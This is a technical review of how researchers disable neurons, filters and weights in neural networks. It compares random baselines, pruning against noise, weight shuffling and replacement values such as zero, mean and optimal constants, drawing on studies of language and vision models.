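The logarithm of perplexity is the average loss per token, so the single-neuron results can be converted to increases in loss and added. In Llama-3.2-1B, the four increases add up to 0.09, so if the effects were additive, changing all four neurons together would give a perplexity of 19.6. The loss actually rose by 11.4, more than 120 times as much. A formula fitted exactly to the results for every single neuron and every pair does little better, predicting a perplexity of about 23 for all four. The slope-and-curvature approximation has terms only for single weights and pairs of weights, so it cannot describe this kind of collapse.

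Such a threshold could arise if neurons back each other up. Suppose four neurons each add 10 to a signal, and the next layer works normally as long as the signal is at least 5. Removing any three neurons leaves a signal of 10 and does no harm. Removing the fourth leaves 0, and the next layer fails. The fourth neuron is no more important than the others, because removing them in any order would give the same result. Qin and colleagues offer a similar explanation, in which the remaining neurons partly compensate for the missing ones. Their results show that the neurons' effects depend on one another, but not how they do so.

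Whether the damage appears suddenly also depends on the measurement. When Lu and colleagues zeroed gate-projection neurons in LLaVA, perplexity stayed stable through the first four and rose sharply with the fifth. But a separate score of how well the model's descriptions matched the pictures declined gradually, and had already fallen from 31 to 21 by the fourth neuron.

Researchers can rarely test every combination of neurons, since 1,000 candidates form about 41 billion sets of four. They instead rank neurons to choose which to remove together, and with a poor ranking they can miss a critical set entirely. Qin and colleagues also ranked neurons by activation size and by gradient size in three models with 70 billion or more parameters. Pruning up to 1,000 neurons from either list caused only modest damage. A critical set can therefore exist even when pruning the top neurons in a gradient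 ranking does little damage.

A search that adds neurons in ranked order can also include neurons that rank highly but contribute nothing to the collapse. The combinations in the table rule this out for the two small Llama models, since leaving out any one neuron prevented the collapse. For Qwen2.5-32B, an experimenter could check this in only 45 tests by restoring each of the 45 neurons in turn while keeping the other 44 at zero. If perplexity stayed just as high with a neuron restored, that neuron would not be necessary for the collapse.

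### How fair were the random comparisons?

*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) examines how language models handle grammar, such as matching a verb to its subject. Researchers picked the top 1% of units using one set of sentences, replaced their activations with an average value, and tested the models on other sentences. Performance fell by 7.88% on average, compared with 5.82% for random units.

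The gaps between chosen and random neurons are much larger in the collapse studies, but the random neurons often came from different parts of the network than the chosen ones. In their main comparisons, Qin and colleagues pruned up to 1,000 random neurons in the three largest models, averaging ten draws, and perplexity rose gradually. In three small models, they made 100 random draws from the up-projection (another matrix in the feed-forward part) and 100 from the attention part, which passes information between tokens. They report no random draws restricted to the down-projection, where most of the critical neurons are.

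Pruning four random outputs of the down-projection in the same layers might do much more harm than pruning four neurons elsewhere. It seems unlikely to raise perplexity past a million, but Qin and colleagues' figures don't show how much of the effect comes from the particular neurons and how much from the matrix they belong to.

Their attention results give a better-matched comparison, because the ranked and random neurons come from the same part of the network.

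| Model | Perplexity before | 1,000 top-ranked attention neurons pruned | 1,000 random attention neurons pruned (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 18.16 | 109.27 | 28.32 ± 14.77 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 17.92 | 24.37 | 28.18 ± 10.25 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 13.47 | 14.83 | 14.10 ± 0.23 |

Changing the ranked neurons did clearly more damage than changing a random set did on average in Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-3B, but slightly less in Llama-3.2-1B. When only ten neurons were changed, the ranked set did no more damage than the random average in any of the three models. The ranking that finds a set with a very large effect in one part of a network therefore doesn't reliably find one in another part.

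For their down-projection results, Lu and colleagues compared the chosen neurons with random ones from the same kind of matrix. They state in a footnote that repeatedly pruning the same number of random, non-critical neurons had a negligible effect, but they give neither the number of draws nor the perplexities. They also did not match the neurons by activation size, which was the only thing that distinguished the chosen neurons in LLaVA. Pruning the next few neurons in the ranking would have been a more demanding comparison, though those too might have had much smaller activations than the top four.

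Among the collapse studies, Ji and colleagues tried the widest range of comparisons. They chose neurons that were highly active on four kinds of task. They report that the collapse did not occur when they instead pruned the equal-sized random sets, much larger random sets, random neurons from the same kinds of matrix, or neurons with large norms. These results rule out several simple explanations, but none of the comparisons matches neurons by activation, the property Ji and colleagues used to choose them.

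Their results also show that pruning random neurons is not always harmless. In Qwen3-8B, pruning 126 random neurons left accuracy on MMLU, the broad multiple-choice test, at about 82%, but accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell from 94.2% to 63.8%. Pruning the 126 chosen neurons reduced both scores to zero. Guessing on MMLU would give about 25%, so a score of zero probably means that the model no longer answered in a form that the scoring program recognised. Pruning the chosen neurons was only moderately worse when measured by perplexity on ordinary web text, which rose from 15.74 to 19.53 with the chosen neurons pruned and to 17.15 with the random ones pruned.

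### Placing the chosen set among random sets

An average over random sets can hide the sets that do the most damage. When Qin and colleagues pruned 1,000 random up-projection neurons in Llama-3.2-1B, perplexity averaged 112.8 over 100 draws, with a standard deviation of 191.4. Because perplexity cannot be below 1, a standard deviation this large means that at least one random set raised it above 400. A chosen set that raised perplexity to 300 would therefore do less damage than at least one random set, even though 300 is far above the random average.

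Ranking the chosen set among the random ones, as suggested earlier for matched channels, uses every draw instead of the average. Statisticians call this a randomisation test. If b of the n random sets do at least as much damage as the chosen one, the p-value is

p = (1 + b)/(1 + n).

Suppose that pruning four chosen neurons raises perplexity from 18 to 40. The experimenter then draws 199 random sets of four neurons, with each neuron matched to a chosen one by layer, kind of matrix and typical activation, and prunes each set separately. If perplexity rises to 40 or more for five of these sets, p = (1 + 5)/(1 + 199) = 0.03. If it does so for none of them, p = 1/200 = 0.005.

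The 1 in the numerator and the 1 in the denominator count the chosen set itself. If the ranking were useless, the chosen set would be like any other draw, equally likely to take any place among the 200, so it would be in the top six 3% of the time. Without the 1, the p-value could be zero, which no finite number of draws can justify.

The formula also means that p cannot reach 0.05 with fewer than 19 draws. The table applies this limit to several studies. One of them, *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026), pruned 2,672 neurons that had close counterparts in a second language model, then pruned random sets of the same size with the same distribution over layers. Pruning the chosen neurons did much more damage.

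| Study | Source of the random neurons | Draws | Smallest possible p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Random order, no matching stated | 5 | 0.17 |
| Qin and colleagues, largest models | No matching stated | 10 | 0.09 |
| Qin and colleagues, small models | Up-projection or attention | 100 | 0.01 |
| *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* | Same distribution over layers | 5 | 0.17 |
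| Lu and colleagues, down-projection | Same kind of matrix | Not stated | Unknown |

A rise in perplexity from 5 to several million should not be dismissed because the p-value is 0.09. The test uses only the rank of the chosen set, not the size of its lead over the random sets, so a report should give both the p-value and the size of the gap. Drawing more random sets would do little to improve a badly matched comparison. For example, ten thousand random sets from the up-projection would not show the effect of changing ordinary neurons in the down-projection.

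Qin and colleagues searched for the worst set by adding neurons until perplexity on their passage had risen tenfold, so the chosen set was bound to do at least that much damage there. Measuring perplexity on other texts shows that the damage was not specific to that passage. For a fair p-value, though, the random sets should go through the same search. An experimenter could put the neurons in 99 random orders, prune from the top of each list until perplexity rises tenfold, and record how many neurons it takes. If the original ranking takes four neurons and every random order takes more, p = 1/100.

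A network could have many critical sets even if the p-value for the chosen set is very small. In a model with a million neurons, a random draw of 1,000 would include all four neurons of a particular set about once in a trillion draws. If a million other sets of four could also cause a collapse, about one draw in a million would include one of them. Mild results from random sets therefore show only that critical sets are rare.

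Some studies use statistical tests across texts rather than across random sets of neurons. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) compares chosen neurons with matched random ones using a t-test over 100 example texts. Such a test shows whether the difference would probably persist with new texts, but if the random neurons come from a single draw, it cannot show whether the difference would persist with other random neurons.

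*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test that shuffles tasks instead of neurons. The researchers looked for neurons that serve one domain, such as language, more than others. Altering the neurons chosen for language reduced accuracy 49 times as much on language tasks as on other tasks. The researchers then reassigned tasks to domains at random 10,000 times to see how often chance would produce such a pattern, which gave a p-value below 0.0001. This supports the claim that the neurons matter more for some tasks than for others, but the test does not compare the chosen neurons with similar neurons elsewhere in the model.

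Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) found in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* that the choice of random sets can also change the verdict. They tested circuits, small subnetworks that other researchers had linked to particular tasks. They removed each circuit and compared the damage with that from removing each of 100 random circuits of the same size. With their settings, a circuit passed if its removal did more damage than at least 96 of the 100 random removals.

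All four circuits from trained language models passed when the random circuits came only from the rest of the network. When the random circuits could come from anywhere, including the circuit under test, only the circuit for predicting variable names in code documentation failed.

Allowing the random draws to include the chosen neurons makes almost no difference when there are four chosen neurons among a million. It matters more for the skill neurons, because Ackermann and Ohmer pruned up to 15% of the network. If they drew from all the neurons, a random 15% would contain 15% of the skill neurons on average, and the gap in their plots would understate the difference between skill neurons and the rest.

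## Pruning compared with noise and shuffling during training

Researchers have also compared pruning with random changes to learn why pruning works. Two studies from 2020 drew sound conclusions from such comparisons, though neither tested whether particular units are critical. In both, the networks kept training after the change, so the rest of the network could adapt.

### Does pruning help by removing weights?

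A network pruned during training often classifies new images slightly better than an unpruned one. The traditional explanation is that a network with fewer weights is less able to fit accidental details of its training images. Bartoldson and colleagues doubted this because larger networks often do better on new images than smaller ones. They proposed that pruning helps by disturbing the network, since the remaining filters must adapt to a damaged signal.

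Pruning a filter removes its weights permanently and also disturbs the layers that use its output. To separate these effects, Bartoldson and colleagues compared pruning with changes that disturb filters temporarily and let them recover. They trained VGG11, an 11-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 for 325 epochs. Every 40 epochs, they pruned the filters with the largest norms in the last four convolutional layers, removing up to 13% of a layer at a time. In total, they removed 30% of the filters in three of these layers and 90% in the last.

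In other runs they kept the schedule and the rule for choosing filters, but replaced pruning with a temporary change:

- zeroing: hold the filters' weights at zero for 1, 50 or 1,105 batches, then let them resume training;
- Gaussian noise: add new random numbers to the filters' weights on every batch, for the same three durations.

Each batch had 128 images and each epoch had 391 batches, so even the longest change lasted less than three epochs out of every 40.

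Bartoldson and colleagues ran each condition ten times. On a poster about the study, they give the unpruned network's accuracy on new images as 85.21% and show the other results only as curves. Their charts of pruning results for this network run from about 85.4% to 86.4%, so the gains are around one percentage point.

| Change to the largest filters | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| Pruning | A gain |
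| Zeroing for 1 batch | Too short for a gain |
| Zeroing for 50 batches | A gain very similar to pruning |
| Zeroing for 1,105 batches | A gain, but the filters did little useful work afterwards |
| Noise for 1 or 50 batches | Too short for a comparable gain |
| Noise for 1,105 batches | A substantial gain |

At the end of training, the researchers also pruned the filters that had returned. Accuracy dropped markedly in every condition except zeroing for 1,105 batches, so in the other conditions the returning filters had usually learned something useful. Zeroing for 1,105 batches was in effect close to permanent pruning, so it is weak evidence about whether removal matters, and the 50-batch condition is much better evidence.

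In another version, they saved the filters' weights before zeroing them and restored them afterwards. If the filters stayed at zero long enough, accuracy again improved about as much as with pruning. The network still relied on the restored filters at the end of training, even when they had been zeroed for 2,480 batches at a time.

### Why noise and pruning could have disagreed

Bartoldson and colleagues set the noise scale to the standard deviation of an unaltered filter in the same layer, whereas the Waterbirds study used a small fixed value.

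In the longer conditions, the noise also accumulated. The researchers tested the network on 79 batches immediately after each change, and in these conditions they added noise on each of those batches too. By the time training resumed, the noise had 79 times the variance of the filter's trained weights, or about nine times their standard deviation. This is closer to random replacement with very large weights than to light added noise.

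Zeroing and noise sent different signals to the rest of the network. Because VGG11 used batch normalisation, a filter of zeros gave a constant output during training, while a filter full of noise gave a random pattern at full strength. The design did not ensure that training with either signal would end at a similar accuracy. In an earlier draft, Bartoldson and colleagues reported that noise lasting up to 1,500 batches improved accuracy, but not as much as pruning did.

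### What the treatments had in common

Zeroing filters for 50 batches raised accuracy about as much as pruning did, even though all the filters came back, so the gain doesn't require permanent removal. If pruning helped only by removing weights, accuracy should have stayed near 85.2%.

If treatments differ in a suspected cause but have the same effect, the effect doesn't require that cause. Anything the treatments share could still explain it. Pruning, zeroing for 50 batches and long-lasting noise all disturbed the largest filters long enough for the other filters to train without their normal signal. The treatments differed in whether the largest filters returned and in what they output in the meantime. Zeroing filters chosen in the same way for a single batch brought no gain, so the disturbance has to last.

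The researchers also removed weights without disturbing the network during training. They used ResNet-18, a smaller version of ResNet-50, and CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. They removed 15% of the weights from each pruned network.

| Treatment of ResNet-18 | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|
| No pruning | 73.28% |
| Pruning before training | 73.11% |
| Pruning the smallest filters during training | 73.22% |
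| Pruning the largest filters during training | 73.41% |

Pruning before training removed as many weights as pruning during training but did not improve accuracy. Pruning the largest filters during training disturbed the network most and gave the best result. The differences are small and come from three runs per treatment, but pruning the largest filters did significantly better, in the statistical sense, than the other two kinds of pruning.

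The size of the disturbance also mattered on CIFAR-10. When Bartoldson and colleagues removed 46% of another ResNet-18, accuracy was 87.65% if they pruned the smallest filters in small steps and 88.03% if they pruned the largest filters in large steps. Too much disturbance did harm, as pruning the largest filters gave only 87.48% when they raised the total to 59%. Pruning the smallest filters in large steps at 59% disturbed the network about as much as pruning the largest had at 46%, and it gave a similar accuracy of 87.95%.

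A NeurIPS reviewer objected to the argument of Bartoldson and colleagues, saying that almost any method of discouraging overfitting might improve such large networks because they had trained without the usual methods, such as weight decay, which keeps weights small. Noise and pruning could then have helped for different reasons. The reviewer also thought that the drops in accuracy just after 50-batch zeroing looked different from those after pruning.

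The researchers responded with experiments that used standard training, and the reviewer withdrew the main objection. Pruned networks still tended to be more accurate when pruning had disturbed them more, but their advantage over an unpruned network nearly vanished. An unpruned ResNet-18 scored 94.35%. Pruning 10% of each layer gave 94.41%, and pruning 6%, which disturbed the network less, gave 94.25%.

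The objection is fair, because a match between pruning and noise can show that removing weights is unnecessary, but not that the two work in the same way. The evidence for a shared mechanism comes mainly from the link between the size of the disturbance and the final accuracy.

The comparison with noise also does not show whether the largest filters were critical, because every treatment altered filters chosen by the same rule. The researchers did not add noise to small or randomly chosen filters.

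### Does it matter which weights go?

In *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization* (2020), Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues studied methods that prune individual weights, rather than whole channels, before training. Pruning this early could save much of the computation needed for training. The researchers kept the method of pruning but changed which weights it removed.

Each method gives every weight a score, removes the weights that it ranks as least useful, and trains the rest. With w for a weight's starting value, g for its gradient and H for the Hessian, the scores are:

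- magnitude pruning: |w|, keeping the largest weights;
- SNIP: |g × w|, keeping weights whose removal should change the loss most;
- GraSP: −w × (Hg), using the entry of Hg for that weight, and removing the highest scores so that the remaining network learns quickly;
- SynFlow: the total strength of all the paths through the network that use the weight, keeping weights on strong paths.

These methods can remove most of a network's weights with little loss of accuracy. In one of the researchers' tests, SNIP removed 97% of the weights in VGG-16, a 16-layer relative of VGG11, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 93.6% to 92.1%. The loss is larger on harder tasks. Removing 80% of ResNet-50's weights reduced accuracy on ImageNet from 76.2% to 71.2%.

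The methods also did better than random pruning. The table gives the largest share of weights that each could remove without reducing accuracy. The last column is for removing the smallest weights after training and then retraining the network.

| Network | Random | SynFlow | SNIP | Magnitude, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 20% | 59% | 59% | 93.1% |
| ResNet-18 | 20% | 79% | 89.3% | 96.5% |

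To test whether SNIP and SynFlow identify important weights, Frankle and colleagues shuffled each method's choices within each layer, leaving the number of weights removed from that layer unchanged. If a method removed 931 of a layer's 1,000 weights and kept 69, the shuffled version also kept 69, but picked them at random. On average, only about five of these would be among the original 69.

Shuffling did not reduce accuracy for any of the four methods when they pruned before training. Accuracy also stayed the same in a separate test, where the researchers pruned the weights each method chose but drew new starting values for the rest from the same Gaussian distribution. The methods' advantage over random pruning must therefore come from how many weights they remove in each layer, since random pruning removes about the same share from every layer.

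Magnitude pruning removes more weights from layers whose weights start out smaller. When Frankle and colleagues gave every layer the same starting scale, magnitude pruning did no better than random pruning.

SynFlow's choices of which individual weights to prune sometimes did harm. It tended to remove every weight in a channel. At the highest level of pruning that magnitude pruning after training could reach without losing accuracy, SynFlow had eliminated 69% of the channels in ResNet-18. Shuffling reduced this to 3.5%. At even heavier pruning, the shuffled version was more accurate than the original on both ResNet-18 and ResNet-20.

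They also reversed the rankings, removing the weights that each method rated most useful. Accuracy fell for magnitude pruning, SNIP and SynFlow. But these methods rank weights across the whole network, so reversing the rankings also changes how many weights each layer loses, and the fall doesn't show that it matters which individual weights are removed. Reversing GraSP's ranking made no difference, which casts doubt on its rationale.

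### When shuffling did reduce accuracy

Finding no difference is convincing only if the test can detect one. Frankle and colleagues showed that their test could do so by applying it to magnitude pruning after training, which could remove 73.8% of ResNet-20's weights without reducing accuracy. The limit fell to 49% when they shuffled which weights were removed or gave the weights new starting values, so both the choice of individual weights and their starting values mattered for pruning after training.

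The pruning choices began to matter fairly early in training. The researchers trained each network for a while, applied magnitude pruning and then trained it again. Shuffling began to reduce accuracy when they pruned ResNet-20 after about 5,000 batches (about 13 of 160 epochs) and VGG-16 after about 26 epochs.

They also ruled out a possible unfair advantage for shuffling. Pruning can leave a weight in place but cut every path from it to the output, and shuffling might reconnect such weights, making the working network larger. At the main levels of pruning they studied, shuffled networks had at most 0.26% more connected weights than the originals. This seems far too little to hide a real benefit from the original choices of which weights to prune.

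In *Why is Pruning at Initialization Immune to Reinitializing and Shuffling?*, Singh and Liu (2021) looked for an explanation in the sizes of the remaining weights. They pruned ResNet-20 and a small digit classifier with the same four methods, using a variant of GraSP, and compared the weights before and after each random change. They measured the difference with the Wasserstein distance, roughly the average distance that values must move to turn one distribution into another.

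Shuffling and new starting values changed the weight distribution by 0.008 to 0.016 on average across layers. Random pruning changed it by 0.041 to 0.065, about three to seven times as much when compared within the same method and network. Singh and Liu suggest that accuracy survives shuffling because each layer keeps a similar distribution of weights, though they do not claim this explains it fully. Their experiment cannot distinguish this explanation from the one based on layer shares, because shuffling and new starting values preserved both the weight distribution and the number of weights removed from each layer, while random pruning preserved neither.

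*Sanity-Checking Pruning Methods* (2020) tested layer shares more directly, using simple shares set by hand without any data and then removing weights at random within each layer. The resulting networks matched or outperformed those from existing methods of pruning before training, which suggests that choosing particular weights was not essential to those methods.

Later studies show that the effect of shuffling depends on the pruning method and the network. *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* (2025) presents a method for pruning early in training. In ResNet-20, its choices of which weights to keep consistently beat shuffled choices, especially when few weights remained. In *Bayesian Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2026), researchers repeatedly trained and pruned Bayesian networks, which learn a range of plausible values for each weight. Shuffling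 the choices within layers gave accuracy close to that of the original choices in ResNet-18 and VGG11, but lower accuracy in a small vision transformer.

### Matching methods and matching units

Bartoldson and colleagues disturbed the filters in different ways but chose them by the same rule. When the results matched, the best explanation was something the methods shared. Frankle and colleagues instead applied the same method to different weights. Matching results in that test count against the claim that the chosen weights are distinctive, because other weights from the same layers would have worked as well.

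On Waterbirds, You and colleagues likewise varied the method on the same channels, so the matching results support only the view that losing the trained signal caused the shift in accuracy.

The equivalent of shuffling there would be to zero random channels in the same layers, as in the matched comparison described earlier. Frankle and colleagues' result for untrained weights cannot replace that comparison, because they trained their networks after the shuffle, and the remaining weights could learn what the task required.

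## Zero, average or random values: when the replacement does the damage

When an experimenter disables a unit, the next layer still receives a number in place of the unit's output. Pruning usually sets that number to zero, while random replacement sets it to a value the trained unit may rarely have produced. The network can then fail because it has lost the unit's information or because the new value disrupts the later layers.

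Suppose a network adds up evidence about a picture, and a positive total means "waterbird". Most of its units together contribute +3 for a waterbird and −3 for a landbird. One other unit outputs 50 for waterbirds and 48 for landbirds. The next layer subtracts 49 from that, so the unit normally contributes +1 or −1. Half the pictures show waterbirds.

| Value in place of the unit's output | Total for a waterbird | Total for a landbird | Accuracy |
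|---|---|---|---|
| No replacement | 4 | −4 | 100% |
| Zero | −46 | −52 | 50% |
| A small random number, such as 0.1 | −45.9 | −51.9 | 50% |
| The unit's average, 49 | 3 | −3 | 100% |
| The unit's output for some other picture | 2 or 4 | −4 or −2 | 100% |

All four replacements remove the unit's information about the picture. Zero and 0.1 also act as overwhelming evidence for a landbird, because the next layer is adjusted to values near 49. The other units are enough to tell the birds apart, but an experimenter who tried only zero and 0.1 would get perfect agreement between them and might conclude that the network needs this unit.

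### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call the two kinds of harm deletion and spoofing. (Ablation means disabling part of a network.) Deletion is the loss of information about the current input. Spoofing happens when the replacement value makes the network process the input as if it were a different one, or in a way it never processed any training input.

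To measure deletion with as little spoofing as possible, they replace a part's output with whichever constant does the least harm. Let M(x) be the network's normal prediction for input x, and let M(x, a) be its prediction when the part always outputs a. The optimal constant is

a* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(M(x, a), M(x)),

where L measures how far apart the two predictions are, and the average covers the inputs for one task. No formula gives a*, so Li and Janson start from the part's mean output and improve it by gradient descent.

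Replacing a part's output with the optimal constant, a*, never does more damage on average than replacing it with zero, the mean or a resampled value (the part's output on another input chosen at random). Let g(a) be the average damage when the part always outputs a. Zeroing gives g(0), using the mean gives g at the mean, and resampling gives an average of g over the part's usual outputs. None of these can be below g(a*), the minimum of g. Since a* contains no information about the current input, Li and Janson attribute all the extra damage from the other replacements to spoofing.

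This argument works only if the replacement is independent of the current input. Li and Janson call such methods total ablation, which includes replacement with zero, the mean or resampled values. They class added Gaussian noise as partial ablation because the original value remains part of the output. If a unit's output and the noise both have a standard deviation of 1, the noisy output still has a correlation of 0.71 with the original. Very light noise does almost no damage, so it can easily do less damage than a*.

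Replacing weights with random values also counts as partial under this definition, because a filter with random weights still computes a weighted sum of its inputs. Its output therefore depends on the picture, though not in the way it did after training. When the weights are tiny and batch normalisation uses stored averages, the output depends only slightly on the picture.

Li and Janson compared the methods on GPT-2 small, an early language model, using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". They disabled each attention head and each feed-forward block in turn. For the median component, the optimal constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero, 33.0% as much as the mean and 17.7% as much as a resampled value. By their reasoning, nearly 90% of the typical damage from zeroing was spoofing.

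The replacement value also affected which components looked most important. Each method ranked components by the damage caused by replacing their output. The reference method replaced each component's output with its output on the same sentence with different names, which keeps most of the context but removes the relevant names. The ranking from the optimal constant had a correlation of 0.907 with the reference ranking, compared with 0.825 for the mean and 0.590 for zero.

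### How far each replacement moves a unit

Much of this pattern follows from how far each method moves the unit's output. Let μ and s be the output's average and standard deviation.

| Replacement | Average squared change in the output |
|---|---|
| Mean | s² |
| Zero | s² + μ² |
| Resampled value | 2s² |
| Added noise with scale σ | σ² |

Resampling a unit's output doubles the average squared change compared with replacing it with its mean, because the original and the replacement both vary around that mean. Replacing the output with zero is the same as using the mean if the unit's average output is zero, but it causes a much larger change if the output is always large.

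If damage grows with the square of the change, as it does in the slope-and-curvature approximation when the slope is zero, resampling a component's output should do twice as much damage as replacing it with its mean. The medians from Li and Janson imply a ratio of about 1.9. They also imply that replacing the output with zero did about three times as much damage as using the mean, which would fit a typical component whose average output is about 1.4 times its standard deviation. These figures are rough because medians over many components need not combine in this way.

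The size of the change does not fully explain the damage. Morcos and colleagues disabled more and more feature maps in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, setting each map either to zero or to its average over the training images, calculated separately for each position. Zero did significantly less damage, so they used it in all their other experiments. They warn that fixing a unit at a value it rarely takes would probably hurt performance drastically.

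The ReLU may explain this. Suppose a channel outputs 0 at 90% of positions and 10 at the rest, where its pattern is present. Its mean is 1, a value it never produces. Replacing every output with the mean gives an average squared change of 9, while replacing every output with zero gives 10, so the mean is slightly closer to the original by this measure. But the channel normally outputs zero where its pattern is absent, and the mean adds a faint trace of the pattern at all those positions. When hundreds of channels are set to their means, the later layers receive faint traces of hundreds of patterns at once, which no real photograph would produce.

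### Large constants in language models

The opposite result appears in language models. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied a handful of activations thousands of times larger than the rest in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. In the 7-billion-parameter model LLaMA2-7B, a short sentence produces about 40,000 activations in each layer's output. Up to four of them are massive. The largest is above 2,500, while the median is 0.2. The massive activations occur in two fixed features, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break.

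Sun and colleagues set the massive activations to zero in the layer where they first appear, then tried setting them to their averages instead. These activations hardly vary from one text to another. Over 100 passages, the largest averaged 2,556.8 with a standard deviation of 141.

| | LLaMA2-7B, perplexity | LLaMA2-7B, accuracy | LLaMA2-13B, perplexity | LLaMA2-13B, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
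| Original | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Set to mean | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

The perplexities are for Wikipedia text, and the accuracies are averages over five question-answering tests. The models work equally well when these activations are set to their means, which are the same for every text, so the activations do not hold anything essential about the text. Sun and colleagues conclude that they act as biases. The zero results alone would make the activations look critical without showing this role.

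By the formulas above, zeroing the largest activation produces about 330 times the squared change that replacing it with the mean does. Resampling would produce only twice the squared change of mean replacement. Small random values would presumably ruin the model, as zeroing does.

Zeroing the massive values also disturbs the rest of the token's representation. Before each attention step, LLaMA2 divides a token's features by their root mean square, a measure of their typical size. In the 7B model, values of about 2,557 and −1,507 in two of a token's 4,096 features make the root mean square about 46, so the division shrinks the ordinary features almost to zero. If the ordinary features have a typical size of 0.5, zeroing the two massive ones makes the others about 90 times larger after the division. The later layers then receive a token unlike any in training.

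As a comparison, Sun and colleagues zeroed an equal number of activations of about median size, and performance did not fall. This is a weak comparison, because zeroing a value of 0.2 changes it very little. Replacing activations with their mean is more informative, because this typically moves the largest activation by about 141, some 700 times the median, and the model still works.

Sun and colleagues found the same pattern in CLIP ViT-L, an image transformer, where zeroing two massive activations cut accuracy substantially and setting them to their means made almost no difference. They also used the mean to test whether registers, extra tokens added to some image transformers, gather information about the whole image, as the engineers who introduced them thought. Fixing every register feature at its average in every layer of four such models changed accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points.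 So accuracy cannot have depended much on information the registers held about each image.

Later studies found that the constants help create attention sinks, tokens that attract most of a model's attention whatever the text is about. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) reports that zeroing the first layer's feed-forward contribution to the first token in LLaMA3 8B prevented massive activations from forming. The sink rate, a measure of how common attention sinks are, fell to zero from between 0.85 and 1.

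A network can depend on such a constant even though other networks work without it. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) shows that other forms of normalisation can eliminate massive activations while leaving the attention sinks in place. Sun and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2 with explicit biases in its attention layers, and it performed as well as the standard version without developing massive activations.

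Removing something can also have the opposite effect from weakening it. In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026), removing attention sinks entirely made performance worse, but moderately weakening them improved it. A pruning result therefore doesn't show whether a smaller change to the same unit would raise or lower accuracy.

In some studies, setting a few neurons to zero made a language model collapse. These studies chose the neurons partly for their large activations or strong responses, so they need the same check, with the neurons fixed at their averages instead of zero. If the models kept working, the collapse would have come from losing a constant rather than information about the text.

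### Four replacement values compared

In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) tested several replacement values on the same neurons. Like Li and Janson, they expected replacement to do harm in two ways, by removing what the neuron computed and by adding noise if the new value is far from the neuron's resting level. They therefore proposed using the neuron's most common value, which they called the peak.

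The experiment altered randomly selected neurons inside the attention heads of four models, and was repeated with three random selections. The table gives the accuracy of three of the models with half of these neurons replaced. Accuracy is the share of tokens predicted correctly for the language models Mistral and RoBERTa, and the share of images classified correctly for ViT.

| Replacement value | Mistral 7B | RoBERTa Large | ViT |
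|---|---|---|---|
| No replacement | 60.1% | 73.0% | 80.3% |
| Peak | 51.3% | 52.6% | 47.7% |
| Mean | 49.7% | 51.1% | 48.7% |
| Zero | 48.0% | 48.7% | 48.7% |
| Resampled | 17.9% to 27.0% | 16.1% to 24.8% | 39.3% |

Replacing neurons' outputs with the peak, the mean or zero gave similar results, but this is weak evidence that the replacement value seldom matters. Most of these neurons have outputs spread symmetrically around zero, so the three values are nearly equal. Their ranking also changed when more neurons were replaced. With 90% of the neurons replaced in RoBERTa, accuracy was 11.2% with zero, 10.5% with the mean and 6.4% with the peak.

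Resampling did the most damage, partly because of the experiment's design. Pochinkov and colleagues took the resampled values from artificial inputs, such as strings of random characters, text written by another model, and images of random pixels. A neuron's output on random pixels may be as unusual as any arbitrary number. A fair test of resampling would take the values from ordinary text or photographs.

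### Gaussian noise and natural replacements

Researchers face a similar choice when they alter a model's input. In activation patching, they run a model on a normal prompt and save its internal activations. They then run it on a corrupted prompt, replace one component's activation with the saved one, and measure how far this restores the correct answer. If the answer is restored, the component presumably carries relevant information.

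Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared two ways of corrupting the prompt. One adds Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the key words (the lists of numbers that represent those words inside the model). The noise has three times the standard deviation of the embeddings. The other method swaps the key words for similar ones, for example changing "The Eiffel Tower is in" to "The Colosseum is in". Both affect the component under test only indirectly, so the experiment differs from adding noise to a chosen unit. It still shows whether artificial and natural disturbances lead to the same conclusions about which parts matter.

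Noise and natural replacements often gave different results. In one experiment, Zhang and Nanda tested GPT-2 XL on 145 pairs of factual prompts, restoring five neighbouring feed-forward layers at a time. The effect peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, which would suggest that the model retrieves facts there, but the peak was much less noticeable with natural replacements. Across different numbers of restored layers, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with natural replacements.

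They also looked for the attention heads that GPT-2 small uses to complete sentences like the one about Mary and John. Earlier researchers had identified many of these heads. When Zhang and Nanda measured the probability of the right name, they found with natural replacements one of the three heads that copy that name into the answer, and with noise they found none. Noise did reveal one of the two heads that detect a repeated name, which they missed with natural replacements.

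Noise also made another head that detects repeated names appear to harm the model, although earlier evidence shows that it helps. This head is in the first layer, so it receives the noisy embeddings directly, and its usual attention pattern largely disappeared. Zhang and Nanda take this as tentative evidence that noise puts the model into states that real text never produces. They recommend natural replacements but do not dismiss results obtained with noise. On some arithmetic problems, natural replacements gave sharper peaks than noise did.

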